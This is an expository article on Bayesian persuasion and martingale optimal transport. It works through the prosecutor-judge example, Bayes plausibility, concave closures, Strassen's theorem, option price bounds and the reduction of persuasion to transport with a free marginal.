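# Martingale Optimal Transport and Bayesian Persuasion

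## What is Bayesian persuasion, and why do posterior beliefs form a martingale?

Bayesian persuasion is a model, used mostly in economics, of how a sender can change a receiver's decision by controlling what information the receiver gets. The sender neither pays the receiver nor lies, and the receiver updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule before acting. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) gave the model its present form, and economists have since used it to study school grades, bank stress tests, medical testing and police patrols.

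Martingale optimal transport comes from probability theory and mathematical finance. The problem is to find the best way to pair two random quantities, each with a given distribution, when the average of the second, given the first, must equal the first. It is connected to Bayesian persuasion because a rational person's beliefs obey the same kind of averaging rule.

### The prosecutor and the judge

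In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The unknown state ω is whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The prosecutor and judge share a prior F, which puts the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and so convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume a conviction.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

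The prosecutor chooses only how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. Formally, the investigation is a signal, a rule fixed in advance that sends message s with probability σ(s | ω) in state ω. The judge sees which signal the prosecutor chose. The state and message are then drawn at random, and the judge reads the message, updates their belief about the state, and rules.

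An investigation that reveals nothing leaves the judge's probability of guilt at 0.3, so the judge always acquits. One that fully reveals the truth leads to a conviction exactly when the defendant is guilty, which is 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can do better with a test that always returns the message g for a guilty defendant, and for an innocent one returns g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7. The joint probabilities are as follows.

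| | message i | message g | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| innocent | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| guilty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

After i, the judge is certain of innocence and acquits. After g, guilt and innocence are equally likely and the judge convicts. The conviction rate is 0.6, double what full disclosure gives.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) shows where the extra convictions come from using ten defendants, three of them guilty, sorted into a "convict" bin and an "acquit" bin. Full disclosure puts the three guilty defendants in the first bin and the seven innocent ones in the second. If the prosecutor moves one innocent defendant to the convict bin, three-quarters of that bin is guilty, so the judge still convicts everyone in it. The prosecutor can move two more, which leaves the bin half guilty. If a fourth were moved, the judge would acquit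 everyone in the bin. No scheme can convict more than six of the ten, because every group the judge convicts must be at least half guilty and only three defendants are guilty.

The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the test and that 70 percent of defendants are innocent, so the judge isn't fooled. But the test doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, since they are right 70 percent of the time, the same as if the judge acquitted everyone without an investigation.

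All of this depends on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor fixes the test before seeing the result and then has to report the result truthfully. A prosecutor free to write the report afterwards would send g for every defendant, so g would carry no information and the judge, still at 0.3, would acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow grant that the assumption is strong, but argue that it fits more settings than one might expect. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and prosecutors already want to disclose unfavourable evidence. Major medical journals accept randomised trials only if researchers registered them before enrolling anyone. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, adds the example of a school that grades its students. The school may know every student's ability perfectly,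 but what matters is that employers know its policy for turning ability into grades.

The courtroom is one of the settings that fit the model less closely, since real trials include witnesses the prosecutor never planned for. Even when the sender cannot commit at all, the model gives an upper bound on the sender's expected payoff, because no other communication game with the same payoffs gives the sender more.

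### Beliefs average back to the prior

The receiver's belief after a message is called the posterior, β. Before the message arrives, β is random, and a signal determines its distribution, τ. The prosecutor's τ puts probability 0.4 on a posterior of 0 and probability 0.6 on a posterior of 0.5, so the average posterior is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the prior.

It has to be. Let βₛ(ω) be the probability that the receiver gives to state ω after message s. By Bayes' rule, Pr(s) βₛ(ω) = σ(s | ω) F(ω), since both sides are the probability that the state is ω and the message is s. Now add up over messages:

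Σₛ Pr(s) βₛ(ω) = F(ω) Σₛ σ(s | ω) = F(ω).

Economists call this requirement, that posteriors average back to the prior, Bayes plausibility.

The converse is the more useful half. Suppose the prior gives every state some probability, and take any distribution τ of posteriors that averages to F. Attach a message s to each posterior βₛ and define

σ(s | ω) = βₛ(ω) τ(βₛ) / F(ω).

For each state these numbers add up to one, because τ averages to F. Message s is sent with total probability τ(βₛ), and a receiver who sees it updates to βₛ by Bayes' rule. So some signal produces τ, and the formula gives it. With the prosecutor's numbers, the probability of g for an innocent defendant is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, call this result the Splitting Lemma and credit it to Blackwell and to Aumann and Maschler. It holds for a single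 receiver. When two receivers get separate messages, each one's beliefs must still average to the prior, but that no longer guarantees that some signal produces the joint distribution of their beliefs.

A martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals the present value. The usual example is the fortune of a gambler who plays only fair games. Bayes plausibility makes the judge's probability of guilt a martingale, because the probability is 0.3 now and its expected value after the evidence is also 0.3. Liang's intuition is that a person who expects new information to move their belief in some direction should have moved it already.

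The martingale property holds for expectations taken under the judge's own prior. Someone who knows the defendant is guilty knows the judge's belief will rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Someone who knows the defendant is innocent expects it to fall, on average, to 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21. The average of these two values, weighted by the prior, is 0.3. The prosecutor therefore cannot change the judge's average belief, but can change the average verdict, because the judge's action jumps at 0.5 instead of moving in proportion to belief.

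If the truth comes out after the trial, the probability of guilt moves once more, to 0 or 1. Half of the defendants at posterior 0.5 move to 1 and half to 0, while those at posterior 0 stay there. Among defendants who share a posterior, the fraction who turn out guilty equals that posterior, so the step from belief to truth is also a martingale. Martingale optimal transport uses this step by treating the choice of a signal as the choice of a joint distribution of posterior and truth in which the average truth at each posterior equals that posterior. Its theorems about which joint distributions are best then become theorems about what a sender should reveal.

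### The concave closure

Since the sender can bring about any τ that averages to the prior, the sender can choose τ directly instead of choosing a signal. Let w(β) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief β and acts on it. The sender then maximizes the average of w(β) under τ, subject to the average of β being F.

With two states, we can plot the prosecutor's payoff w against the probability of guilt β. The payoff is 0 for β below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 on. A signal with two messages corresponds to two points on this graph, and its expected payoff is the height at the prior of the line segment joining them. The segment from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has height 0.6 at the prior of 0.3. The highest payoff achievable at each prior gives the concave closure of w, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below w. For the prosecutor, it equals 2β up to 0.5 and 1 from there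 on.

The value of the best signal is the height of the concave closure at the prior, and the sender gains from persuasion exactly when that height exceeds the value of w there. At any prior of 0.5 or more, the judge convicts without a signal, so the two values are equal and the prosecutor gains nothing. No disclosure is optimal when w is concave everywhere, and full disclosure is optimal when w is convex everywhere. The closure is also the lower envelope of the straight lines that lie on or above the whole graph of w. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, interpret these lines as prices on the states.

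Kamenica's survey traces the construction to 1966, when Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it after the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had hired them as part of a group of economists. One worry was that the American negotiating strategy might reveal the US arsenal to the Russians. For about four decades the idea remained a tool for analysing repeated games.

The picture gets harder to draw as the number of states grows. A belief over n states is a list of n probabilities that sum to one, so n − 1 of them are free to vary. With two states, the beliefs form a line segment. With three, they form a triangle, and w can still be drawn as a surface above it. With four, they fill a solid tetrahedron, and the graph of w needs a fourth dimension. With a continuum of states, the space of beliefs has infinitely many dimensions. The closure is still the right answer, but finding it requires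 knowing how w behaves over the whole space. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) shows how fast the computation can grow when the receiver puts extra weight on bad outcomes. Its method divides the space of beliefs into regions with flat boundaries, and N boundaries in d dimensions can create on the order of N^d regions. The computation takes polynomial time when the number of states is fixed, but each added state raises the exponent.

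The sender's problem is much easier to solve for an ordinary receiver with short lists of states and actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender loses nothing by using messages that only recommend an action. This turns the problem into a linear programme with one unknown for each pair of action and state, which computers solve routinely. The problem becomes hard again when a compact description covers an enormous number of states. Kamenica reports a theorem of Dughmi and Xu that computing the sender's best payoff is in general #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a problem, and counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

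### When only the posterior mean matters

Many problems avoid this growth because the receiver's action depends on a single number. Suppose the state ω is a number, and let x be the posterior mean, the expected state under the receiver's posterior. A politician who chooses a policy a to minimise the expected squared distance from the ideal policy ω has an expected loss of (a − x)² plus the posterior variance of ω. The choice of a affects only the first term, so the politician picks a = x. Similarly, a risk-neutral buyer choosing between a product of unknown value ω and an outside option worth c accepts the product when x is at least c. In both cases, a receiver who is sure of the state acts the same as one who is very unsure, provided their posterior means are equal.

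If the sender's payoff also depends on the posterior only through its mean x, we can write it as v(x). This is called mean persuasion, or moment persuasion when x is a vector of several means. It includes every problem with two states in which the sender's payoff does not depend on the true state. For example, if innocence is labeled 0 and guilt 1, the posterior mean is the probability of guilt.

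Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbyist example shows how much the reduction can simplify a problem. The lobbyist faces the politician just described and wants the policy αω + (1 − α)ω*, a compromise between the right policy and a fixed pet policy ω*. The lobbyist's loss is the squared distance from that compromise. When the square is expanded, the signal affects the average of only one term, (2α − 1)x². So however extreme ω* is, the lobbyist should commission a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2, because the payoff is then convex in x, and no study if α is below 1/2.

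The concave closure of v, drawn over posterior means, determines whether the sender can gain from persuasion, as Kamenica and Gentzkow prove, but it can overstate the size of the gain. Let the state be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let v(x) = x². The concave closure equals 1 everywhere between −1 and 1. The sender would need every posterior mean to be −1 or 1 to get an expected payoff of 1, but a message sent in state 0 cannot produce either. Since v is convex, full disclosure is best, and it gives the sender an expected payoff of 2/3.

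The buyer example is less artificial. Let the product's value be uniform between 0 and 1 and the outside option be worth 0.7. The customers who buy must have an average value of at least 0.7, and the largest such group is everyone above 0.4, or 60 percent of customers. The best signal therefore tells the worst-matched 40 percent not to buy and leaves the rest just willing to buy. The closure at the prior mean of 0.5 is higher, at 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Selling to 71 percent of customers would require those turned away to have an average value of exactly zero, and almost nobody's value is zero.

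The posterior means must average to the prior mean, and they also can't be more spread out than the states, because pooling several states under one message replaces them with their average. The precise condition is that the distribution G of posterior means lies below the prior distribution F in convex order, a ranking of distributions by spread that Strassen's theorem connects to martingales.

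## What is martingale optimal transport?

Ordinary optimal transport is about matching two distributions as well as possible. Gaspard Monge posed the original problem in the eighteenth century: given a heap of soil and the shape it should take somewhere else, which part should go where? Economists use the same mathematics to match workers with jobs, and Fahli and Galichon (2026), in *Optimal Transport in Economics*, set the problem out in those terms. Let G(x) be the share of workers of type x, F(ω) the share of jobs of type ω, and r(x, ω) the output of a type-x worker in a type-ω job. A plan is a table of nonnegative numbers π(x, ω) with

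Σ_ω π(x, ω) = G(x) for every x, and Σₓ π(x, ω) = F(ω) for every ω.

The best plan has the largest total Σ π(x, ω) r(x, ω). With continuous distributions, integrals replace the sums.

Since all the entries of π add up to one, π is also a joint probability distribution of x and ω. It is called a coupling of G and F, and G and F are its marginals. At least one coupling always exists, because random matching gives π(x, ω) = G(x)F(ω). A coupling may split a type, sending some of its workers to one kind of job and some to another, but ordinary transport often doesn't need splitting. If a market has whole numbers of workers and jobs, some optimal plan assigns each worker to a single job. If x and ω are numbers and the cost of a match is the squared distance between them, the optimal coupling matches them in order, from lowest to highest.

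### Adding the martingale constraint

Martingale optimal transport keeps the marginals and the reward, and adds one equation for each x:

Σ_ω π(x, ω)(ω − x) = 0.

Dividing this by G(x) gives E[ω | x] = x, the condition that posterior means satisfy. The new equations are linear in π, so with finitely many points the problem is still a linear programme.

Under the martingale constraint, a coupling that sends each x to a single ω must send it to ω = x, which is possible only if G and F are the same distribution. If they differ, some x must be split among several values of ω. Squared distance, the most important cost function in ordinary optimal transport, also stops being useful, because every martingale coupling of G and F has the same cost. In a martingale coupling E[xω] = E[x²], so E[(ω − x)²] = E[ω²] − E[x²], which depends only on the marginals, as Beiglböck and Juillet (2016) point out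 in *On a problem of optimal transport under marginal martingale constraints*.

To see how much choice remains, let G put probability 1/2 on each of −1 and 1, and let F put 1/3 on each of −2, 0 and 2. Let t be the probability of going from −1 to 2. The average destination from −1 must be −1, so the probability of going to −2 is 1/2 + t, which leaves 1/2 − 2t for 0. This determines the row for x = 1, because the two rows must average to 1/3 in every column.

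| | to −2 | to 0 | to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from −1 | 1/2 + t | 1/2 − 2t | t |
| from 1 | 1/6 − t | 1/6 + 2t | 2/3 − t |

The second row automatically averages 1 because F and G both have mean zero. No entry can be negative, so t ranges from 0 to 1/6, and each value gives a different martingale coupling.

The reward xω² is higher when the extreme states are paired with x = 1 than with x = −1. The average of ω² is 10/3 − 8t given x = 1 and 2 + 8t given x = −1, so the expected reward is half the difference, 2/3 − 8t. It falls from 2/3 at t = 0 to −2/3 at t = 1/6. Ordinary transport would allow any value from −4/3 to 4/3. Reaching 4/3 requires pairing x = 1 only with the states −2 and 2. Since x = 1 has half the mass and the state 2 has only a third, at least a sixth would have to come from −2. The average state given x = 1 would then be at most 2/3, but the martingale constraint requires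 it to be 1.

### Options and the prices that fix the marginals

The problem comes from finance. A call option with strike K pays the amount by which an asset's price exceeds K on a given date, and nothing if the price is lower. Calls trade in large volumes, so their prices are easy to observe. To price a more complicated contract, a bank usually picks a model of how the asset moves, fits it to the call prices, and computes the contract's value. But models fitted to the same call prices can give very different values for the same contract, so Beiglböck, Henry-Labordère and Penkner (2011), in *Model-independent Bounds for Option Prices*, look for the lowest and highest values that any fitted model could give.

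Call prices determine the distribution of the asset's price on the date the calls expire. Suppose a trader buys 1/ε calls with strike K and sells 1/ε calls with strike K + ε. The package pays 1 if the asset ends above K + ε, 0 if it ends below K, and an amount between 0 and 1 otherwise. As ε shrinks, the cost of the package approaches the probability that the asset ends above K, as Breeden and Litzenberger observed. These probabilities are implied by market prices and need not be anyone's forecast. If the interest rate is zero, the expected later price under these probabilities, given the current price, must equal the current price. Otherwise a trader could make money without risk.

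Call prices for two dates determine G (the distribution of the earlier price) and F (the distribution of the later one), but not their coupling, except that the pair must be a martingale. A contract that depends on both prices has a lowest and a highest value over all martingale couplings, with its payoff corresponding to r. Beiglböck and his co-authors allow any finite number of dates. They prove that, under mild conditions on the payoff, some coupling attains the bound, and the bound equals the value of the dual problem, which is to find the best trading strategy that hedges the contract.

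Adding 10 to every number in the example gives a small market. The asset costs 10 today, will cost 9 or 11 next month, and 8, 10 or 12 the month after. A contract that pays 1 if the price first falls to 9 and then rises to 12 has value t/2, so the prices of all the calls restrict its value only to the range from 0 to 1/12. The forward-starting straddle, which pays the absolute change in price between the two dates, has the same value, 7/6, under every coupling in this market, but its value varies in richer markets. Hobson and Neuberger studied its highest value before the general theory existed. *Robust price bounds for the forward starting straddle* (Hobson and Klimmek, 2013) finds the coupling that gives the lowest value, under an assumption about where the two distributions put their mass.

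Galichon, Henry-Labordère and Touzi (2014), in *A stochastic control approach to no-arbitrage bounds given marginals*, developed the continuous-time version in parallel. In their setting, the investor knows today's price and the call prices for a single later date, so G is concentrated at a single point. Only one coupling of G with F exists, so only the path the price takes between the two dates is undetermined. That path matters for lookback options, whose payoff depends on the highest price reached.

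### Convex order and Strassen's theorem

A martingale coupling need not exist. If we swap the marginals in the example, mass starts at −2, 0 and 2 and has to end at −1 and 1. The mass that starts at 2 would need an average final position of 2, which is impossible because no mass ends above 1. Martingales can only spread mass out, and convex order makes "more spread out" precise.

G is below F in convex order if E[φ(x)] ≤ E[φ(ω)] for every convex function φ, where x has distribution G and ω has distribution F. Taking φ(s) = s and φ(s) = −s shows that the two means are equal, and taking φ(s) = s² then shows that F has at least as large a variance. But a larger variance does not guarantee convex order. Suppose F puts probability 0.96 on 0 and 0.02 on each of −10 and 10. Its variance is 4, against 1 for the G in the example, yet its average distance from zero is 0.4, against 1 for G. Since |s|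 is convex, G is not below F in convex order.

To check convex order between two distributions with equal means, it is enough to compare the expected call payoffs max(s − k, 0) for every strike k, because sums of straight lines and positive combinations of call payoffs can approximate any convex function on the line. In finance, therefore, convex order means that a later call never costs less than an earlier one with the same strike. If a later call cost less, a trader could buy it, sell the earlier one and keep the difference. If the share price is below k on the first date, the trader owes nothing. If it is above k, the trader borrows a share, sells it, pays the buyer of the earlier call and has k left over. The later call then lets the trader buy the share back for at most k.

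Strassen's theorem is that a martingale coupling of G and F exists exactly when G is below F in convex order, provided both have finite means. Strassen proved it for sequences of distributions in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965). Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya had already proved it in 1929 for random numbers with finitely many possible values, and Sherman extended that to vectors in 1951.

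The easy direction follows from Jensen's inequality. If π is a martingale coupling, the average of ω given x is x, so E[φ(ω) | x] ≥ φ(x) for every convex φ. Averaging over x gives E[φ(ω)] ≥ E[φ(x)].

For the other direction, Armbruster (2016), in *A Short Proof of Strassen's Theorem Using Convex Analysis*, uses Farkas' lemma. If a system of linear equations has no nonnegative solution, the lemma supplies a combination of the equations that is plainly impossible. Here the unknowns are the entries π(x, ω), and the equations are the row totals, the column totals and the martingale condition. If no martingale coupling exists, there are numbers a(ω), b(x) and c(x) such that

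a(ω) ≥ b(x) + c(x)(ω − x) for every x and ω,

and yet Σ b(x)G(x) > Σ a(ω)F(ω). For each x, the right-hand side of the inequality is a straight line in ω. Let φ be the function that equals the highest of these lines at every point. It is convex. It lies nowhere above a at the states, and nowhere below b at the points x. Hence

E[φ(x)] ≥ Σ b(x)G(x) > Σ a(ω)F(ω) ≥ E[φ(ω)],

and φ is a convex function that breaks the order. So whenever the order holds, a coupling exists. (Armbruster writes the argument with concave functions, which only flips the signs.) The argument works for vectors too, with c(x) a vector of slopes. In the dual problem, a and c become the price function p and the martingale multiplier q.

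Farkas' lemma doesn't construct the coupling, but Beiglböck and Juillet do when G has finitely many points. We take one point x of G, with mass α, order the mass of F from left to right, and slide a window covering an amount α across it. The average state in the window rises continuously, and convex order guarantees that it starts at or below x and ends at or above x, so at some position it equals x. We send x to the mass in that window, remove both, and repeat with what is left, which is still in convex order. For a general G, we approximate G by distributions with finitely many points and take a limit.

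In the example, suppose we begin with −1, whose mass is 1/2. The window in its leftmost position holds all the mass at −2 and half the mass at 0, for an average of −4/3. When we slide it right until the average is −1, it holds mass 1/4 from −2 and 1/4 from 0. So −1 goes to −2 and 0 with equal probability, which is the coupling with t = 0. If we begin with 1 instead, we get t = 1/6, so the two orders produce the two ends of the family. Working from left to right gives what Beiglböck and Juillet call the left-curtain coupling, which is optimal for a class of rewards.

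Strassen's theorem requires finite means, but *Martingale representations without finite or well-defined mean* (Côté, Hu and Wang, 2026) extends it to every pair of distributions on the line by conditioning on more information than x alone. For example, let x always be 0 and let ω have the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric around zero but has tails so heavy that its mean is undefined. The expected value of ω given x does not exist. But if we also condition on the size of ω, without its sign, ω is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its expected value is 0, as the theorem requires. In several dimensions, the equivalence does not hold in general without finite means.

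### Where the integrals touch

On the line, convex order reduces to comparing two curves. Define the gap at k as

D(k) = ∫ from −∞ to k of [Pr(ω ≤ s) − Pr(x ≤ s)] ds.

If F and G have the same mean, G is below F in convex order exactly when D(k) ≥ 0 for every k. This is equivalent to the call test because D(k) = E[max(ω − k, 0)] − E[max(x − k, 0)].

The gap also measures how much mass crosses k. Take any martingale coupling and split the expected call payoffs according to whether x lies above k. For x above k, the martingale property lets us replace x − k by ω − k on average. What remains after cancelling is

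D(k) = E[max(ω − k, 0) when x ≤ k] + E[max(k − ω, 0) when x > k].

The first term is the mass that starts at or below k and lands above it, weighted by how far above k it lands. The second is the mass that starts above k and lands below it, weighted by how far below k it lands. Neither can be negative, so if D(k) = 0, both are zero and no martingale coupling moves mass across k.

The table compares F from the example with a variant F′ that puts probability 1/4 on −2, 1/2 on 0 and 1/4 on 2. The entries under G, F and F′ are the integrals of their distribution functions up to k.

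| k | G | F | gap for F | F′ | gap for F′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 5/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For F, the gap at 0 is 1/6. Mass that moves from −1 to 2 contributes t to this gap, and mass that moves from 1 to −2 contributes the remaining 1/6 − t. So t is the upward part of a fixed amount of crossing, which is why the family has one parameter and why t cannot exceed 1/6. For F′, the gap at 0 is zero, so no mass can cross 0. Mass at −1 must split equally between −2 and 0, and mass at 1 must split equally between 0 and 2, so there is only one martingale coupling.

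The gap is positive on open intervals separated by the points where it closes. *Complete Duality for Martingale Optimal Transport on the Line* (Beiglböck, Nutz and Touzi, 2017) calls these intervals irreducible components. Each has its own share of G and F, and every martingale coupling consists of a separate coupling for each interval. Mass outside the intervals stays where it is, with ω = x. If F has positive mass at a barrier, that mass may be split between the two neighbouring intervals. For example, the mass that F′ has at 0 is split equally between (−2, 0) and (0, 2).

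Within an interval, the martingale condition rules out no further pairs (x, ω). Beiglböck, Nutz and Touzi prove that if every martingale coupling gives a set of pairs probability zero, then every pair in the set crosses a barrier, except for pairs whose x or ω lies in a set of probability zero under its marginal. In ordinary transport, only the marginals can rule pairs out. In several dimensions, convex regions replace the intervals, and there can be uncountably many of them.

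Wang (2026), in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*, uses the same picture to describe what a signal discloses. A sender can pool states within the intervals and reveals the isolated points outside them. For the buyer with an outside option worth 0.7, the best signal pools the values below 0.4 at a mean of 0.2 and the rest at 0.7. At k = 0.4 both integrals equal 0.08, so the gap between them is zero. Any signal that produces these two posterior means with these probabilities must therefore separate the values below 0.4 from those above it.

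The buyer problem also arises in option pricing when the marginals are not known exactly. Dealers buy a call at one price and sell it at a higher one, so their quotes are consistent with a range of distributions. Liang, Nutz and colleagues (2026), in *Bid-Ask Martingale Optimal Transport*, fit one distribution to the lower quotes and one to the higher, and allow every distribution that lies between the two in convex order. In their example, a contract pays 100 if the S&P 500 index ends at least 5 percent above its forward price. The contract is worth 37.14 using the average of the two distributions, but the highest value consistent with the quotes is 46.84.

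If dealers quote no buying prices, the lower distribution shrinks to a single point at today's price, and G can be any distribution below the upper distribution F. A contract that pays 1 when the price reaches K is then worth the most when all of F above a cutoff is pooled at K, with the cutoff chosen so that the pooled part averages K. If F is uniform between 0 and 1 and K is 0.7, this is the buyer's problem again, with the same answer. In both problems, F is fixed and G can be any distribution below it.

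## How does a persuasion problem become a martingale transport problem?

Bayes plausibility makes the step from prior to posterior a martingale, but this step is not the transport problem, because it leaves the sender no coupling to choose. Before any message arrives, the expected state is the prior mean, which is a single point, and a single point can be coupled with another distribution in only one way.

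The transport problem matches posterior means x with states ω, which is the later step, from the receiver's belief to the true state. The sender's signal determines which values of x are paired with which values of ω. The prosecutor's table of joint probabilities is therefore already a martingale coupling, with message i corresponding to x = 0 and message g to x = 0.5.

Let V(x, ω) be the sender's payoff when the posterior mean is x and the state is ω. The sender chooses a joint distribution π of x and ω to

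maximise E[V(x, ω)], subject to ω having distribution F and E[ω | x] = x.

Kolotilin's *Optimal information disclosure* (2018) takes a linear programming approach to persuasion, in which the sender chooses a joint distribution of messages x and states ω. The receiver has a private type and either acts or doesn't, and each message corresponds to the type that is just indifferent after seeing it. If acting is worth the state minus the type, the indifferent type equals the posterior mean, so the condition on messages becomes E[ω | x] = x. *Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2025) made the connection to martingale optimal transport explicit.

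### From signals to couplings and back

Take any signal σ, and let x(s) be the expected state after message s. To get π, we add up the probabilities of all the messages that lead to the same mean:

π(x, ω) = Σ σ(s | ω) F(ω), where the sum runs over messages s with x(s) = x.

Summing π(x, ω) over x brings in every message once, and the probabilities σ(s | ω) add up to one, so the result is F(ω). The martingale condition holds too. By the definition of x(s), each message satisfies

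Σ_ω σ(s | ω) F(ω) (ω − x(s)) = 0,

and adding these equations over the messages with mean x gives Σ_ω π(x, ω)(ω − x) = 0. The sender's expected payoff is the same whether we compute it from σ or from π, because V depends on the message only through x.

Conversely, take any π that satisfies the two conditions. As in the Splitting Lemma, we divide by the prior, now with the posterior means themselves as messages:

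σ(x | ω) = π(x, ω) / F(ω).

For each state, these probabilities add up to one because π has state marginal F. A receiver who sees message x assigns state ω the probability π(x, ω)/G(x), where G(x) is the total probability of x. This belief has mean x by the martingale condition. So the sender can announce the number x, and a receiver who updates by Bayes' rule will agree that it is the expected state. When the state is continuous, the conditional distribution of x given ω replaces the ratio π(x, ω)/F(ω).

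Different signals can give the same π. Suppose the state ω is uniform between −1 and 1. One signal reveals nothing, and another reveals the size of ω but hides its sign. The receiver learns much more from the second signal, but every message still has mean 0, as Kolotilin points out, so both signals put all of π at x = 0. The difference does not affect either side's behaviour or the sender's payoff, as long as the receiver's action depends only on the mean.

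A best π exists under mild conditions. Dworczak and Kolotilin assume that the payoff is bounded and takes the higher value wherever it jumps. The prosecutor's payoff meets this condition because the judge convicts at exactly 0.5. If the judge acquitted at 0.5, the prosecutor could get as close as desired to a conviction rate of 0.6 but could never reach it. When the states are unbounded, a sequence of better and better signals might also send posterior means off to infinity. Kramkov and Xu (2019), in *An optimal transport problem with backward martingale constraints motivated by insider trading*, rule this out when the state has a finite second moment, since x is an average of states and E[x²] is therefore at most E[ω²].

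### The first marginal is free

In martingale transport both marginals are given, whereas in persuasion only F is given and G is determined by the solution. Kolotilin and his co-authors describe martingale transport as their own problem with the receiver's action equal to the posterior mean and the distribution of actions fixed in advance. Kramkov and Xu call the problem with only the later marginal fixed a "backward" problem, and Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras (2025), in *Persuasion in Lemons Markets*, call it martingale optimal transport with a free marginal.

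A labour market example shows why G might be free. When workers are matched with jobs, the number of jobs of each type is known in advance. Kolotilin and his co-authors instead consider firms that differ only in whom they employ. A firm's type x is the average ability of its workers, and a worker of ability ω produces V(x, ω) there, because colleagues affect each other's output. The number of firms of each type isn't known in advance, because a firm has no type until it has workers. Malamud and Schrimpf (2021) make a similar comparison in *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction*. Monge's factories have fixed locations, whereas a sender also chooses where to put the factories.

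The same problem arises in option pricing when calls trade for only one of the two dates. Kolotilin and his co-authors give the example of a firm that will go public between the dates, so only its later share price has a liquid options market. Acciaio, Beiglböck and colleagues (2013), in *A model-free version of the fundamental theorem of asset pricing*, had already studied contract prices when only the final distribution is known. The three readings correspond as follows.

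| | ω, with given distribution F | x, with free distribution G | V(x, ω) |
|---|---|---|---|
| persuasion | state | posterior mean | sender's payoff |
| labour market | worker's ability | average ability in the firm | worker's output |
| option pricing | later price | earlier price | contract's payoff |

Losing the earlier call prices widens the range of possible values for a contract. The contract that pays 1 if the asset first falls to 9 and then rises to 12 was worth at most 1/12 when the earlier price had to be 9 or 11. If G is free, the bound rises to 1/9. Since 12 is 3 above 9 and 8 is 1 below it, each unit of mass that goes from 9 to 12 needs three units that go from 9 to 8 to balance it. The mass at 8 is only 1/3, so at most 1/9 can go from 9 to 12.

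Because G is free, the sender's problem always has a feasible π, whereas a martingale coupling of two given marginals may not exist. Full disclosure (x = ω) and no disclosure (x equal to the prior mean) both satisfy the conditions. Some rewards also have the same expected value under every feasible π when G is fixed, but not when G is free. For example, with G free, the expected squared distance between x and ω ranges from zero under full disclosure to the prior variance under no disclosure.

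Kramkov and Xu study a cost related to squared distance, (x₁ − ω₁)(x₂ − ω₂), where (ω₁, ω₂) is the state and (x₁, x₂) is the posterior mean. Its average under any martingale coupling is E[ω₁ω₂] − E[x₁x₂], so when G is fixed, every coupling has the same average cost. When G is free, the problem is to maximise E[x₁x₂]. If the state is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability, revealing it gives 1 and revealing nothing gives 0. If it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability, revealing it gives −1, so it is better to reveal nothing. In general, the sender wants to reveal what moves the two coordinates together and hide what moves them apart. Kramkov and Xu apply this to a market where an insider knows both an asset's final value and the orders of uninformed traders. At the optimum, x₁ is the total order and x₂ is the price.

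### Choosing G first and the coupling second

By Strassen's theorem, the possible first marginals G of a feasible π are exactly the distributions below F in convex order. We can therefore solve the sender's problem in two stages. First, for each such G, we solve a martingale transport problem to find T(G), the best payoff over martingale couplings of G and F. Then we choose the G with the largest T(G).

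If the payoff is v(x), the inner problem is trivial, because every coupling of G and F gives the same payoff, E[v(x)] under G. Only the choice of G remains:

maximise E[v(x)] over distributions G below F in convex order.

This is mean persuasion, and Kolotilin proves the reduction, which also covers some payoffs that depend on the state. Adding a term a(ω) doesn't change the optimal solution, since the term's average depends only on F. A term b(x)ω has the same average as b(x)x, by the martingale condition. So any payoff of the form v(x) + a(ω) + b(x)ω is equivalent to the mean-persuasion payoff v(x) + b(x)x. This is why the lobbyist's problem reduced to x².

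Kolotilin's school example is a mean persuasion problem small enough to solve by hand. A student is good with probability 0.2, and an employer hires if the probability is at least 0.5. The employer sees the grade that the school gives and then holds an interview, which gives the right answer with probability p. The school needs only three grades. Grade A raises the probability to p, which is just enough for the employer to hire even after a bad interview. Grade B raises it to 1 − p, which is just enough after a good interview. Grade C shows that the student is bad. After a B, the chance of a good interview is 2p(1 − p), so the school's problem is to

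maximise Pr(A) + 2p(1 − p) Pr(B), subject to p Pr(A) + (1 − p) Pr(B) = 0.2,

with the two probabilities adding up to at most one. The equation is Bayes plausibility. With two states there is no other condition, because every distribution on [0, 1] with mean 0.2 is below F in convex order. An A produces 1/p hires per unit of the 0.2, and a B produces 2p, so the school prefers A's when p is below 1/√2, or about 0.71. If p is 0.6, it gives A's to a third of its students and all of them get jobs. If p is 0.75, it gives B's to 80 percent of its students. The employer hires 37.5 percent of these, or 30 percent of all students, whereas A's would have led to jobs for only 27 percent.

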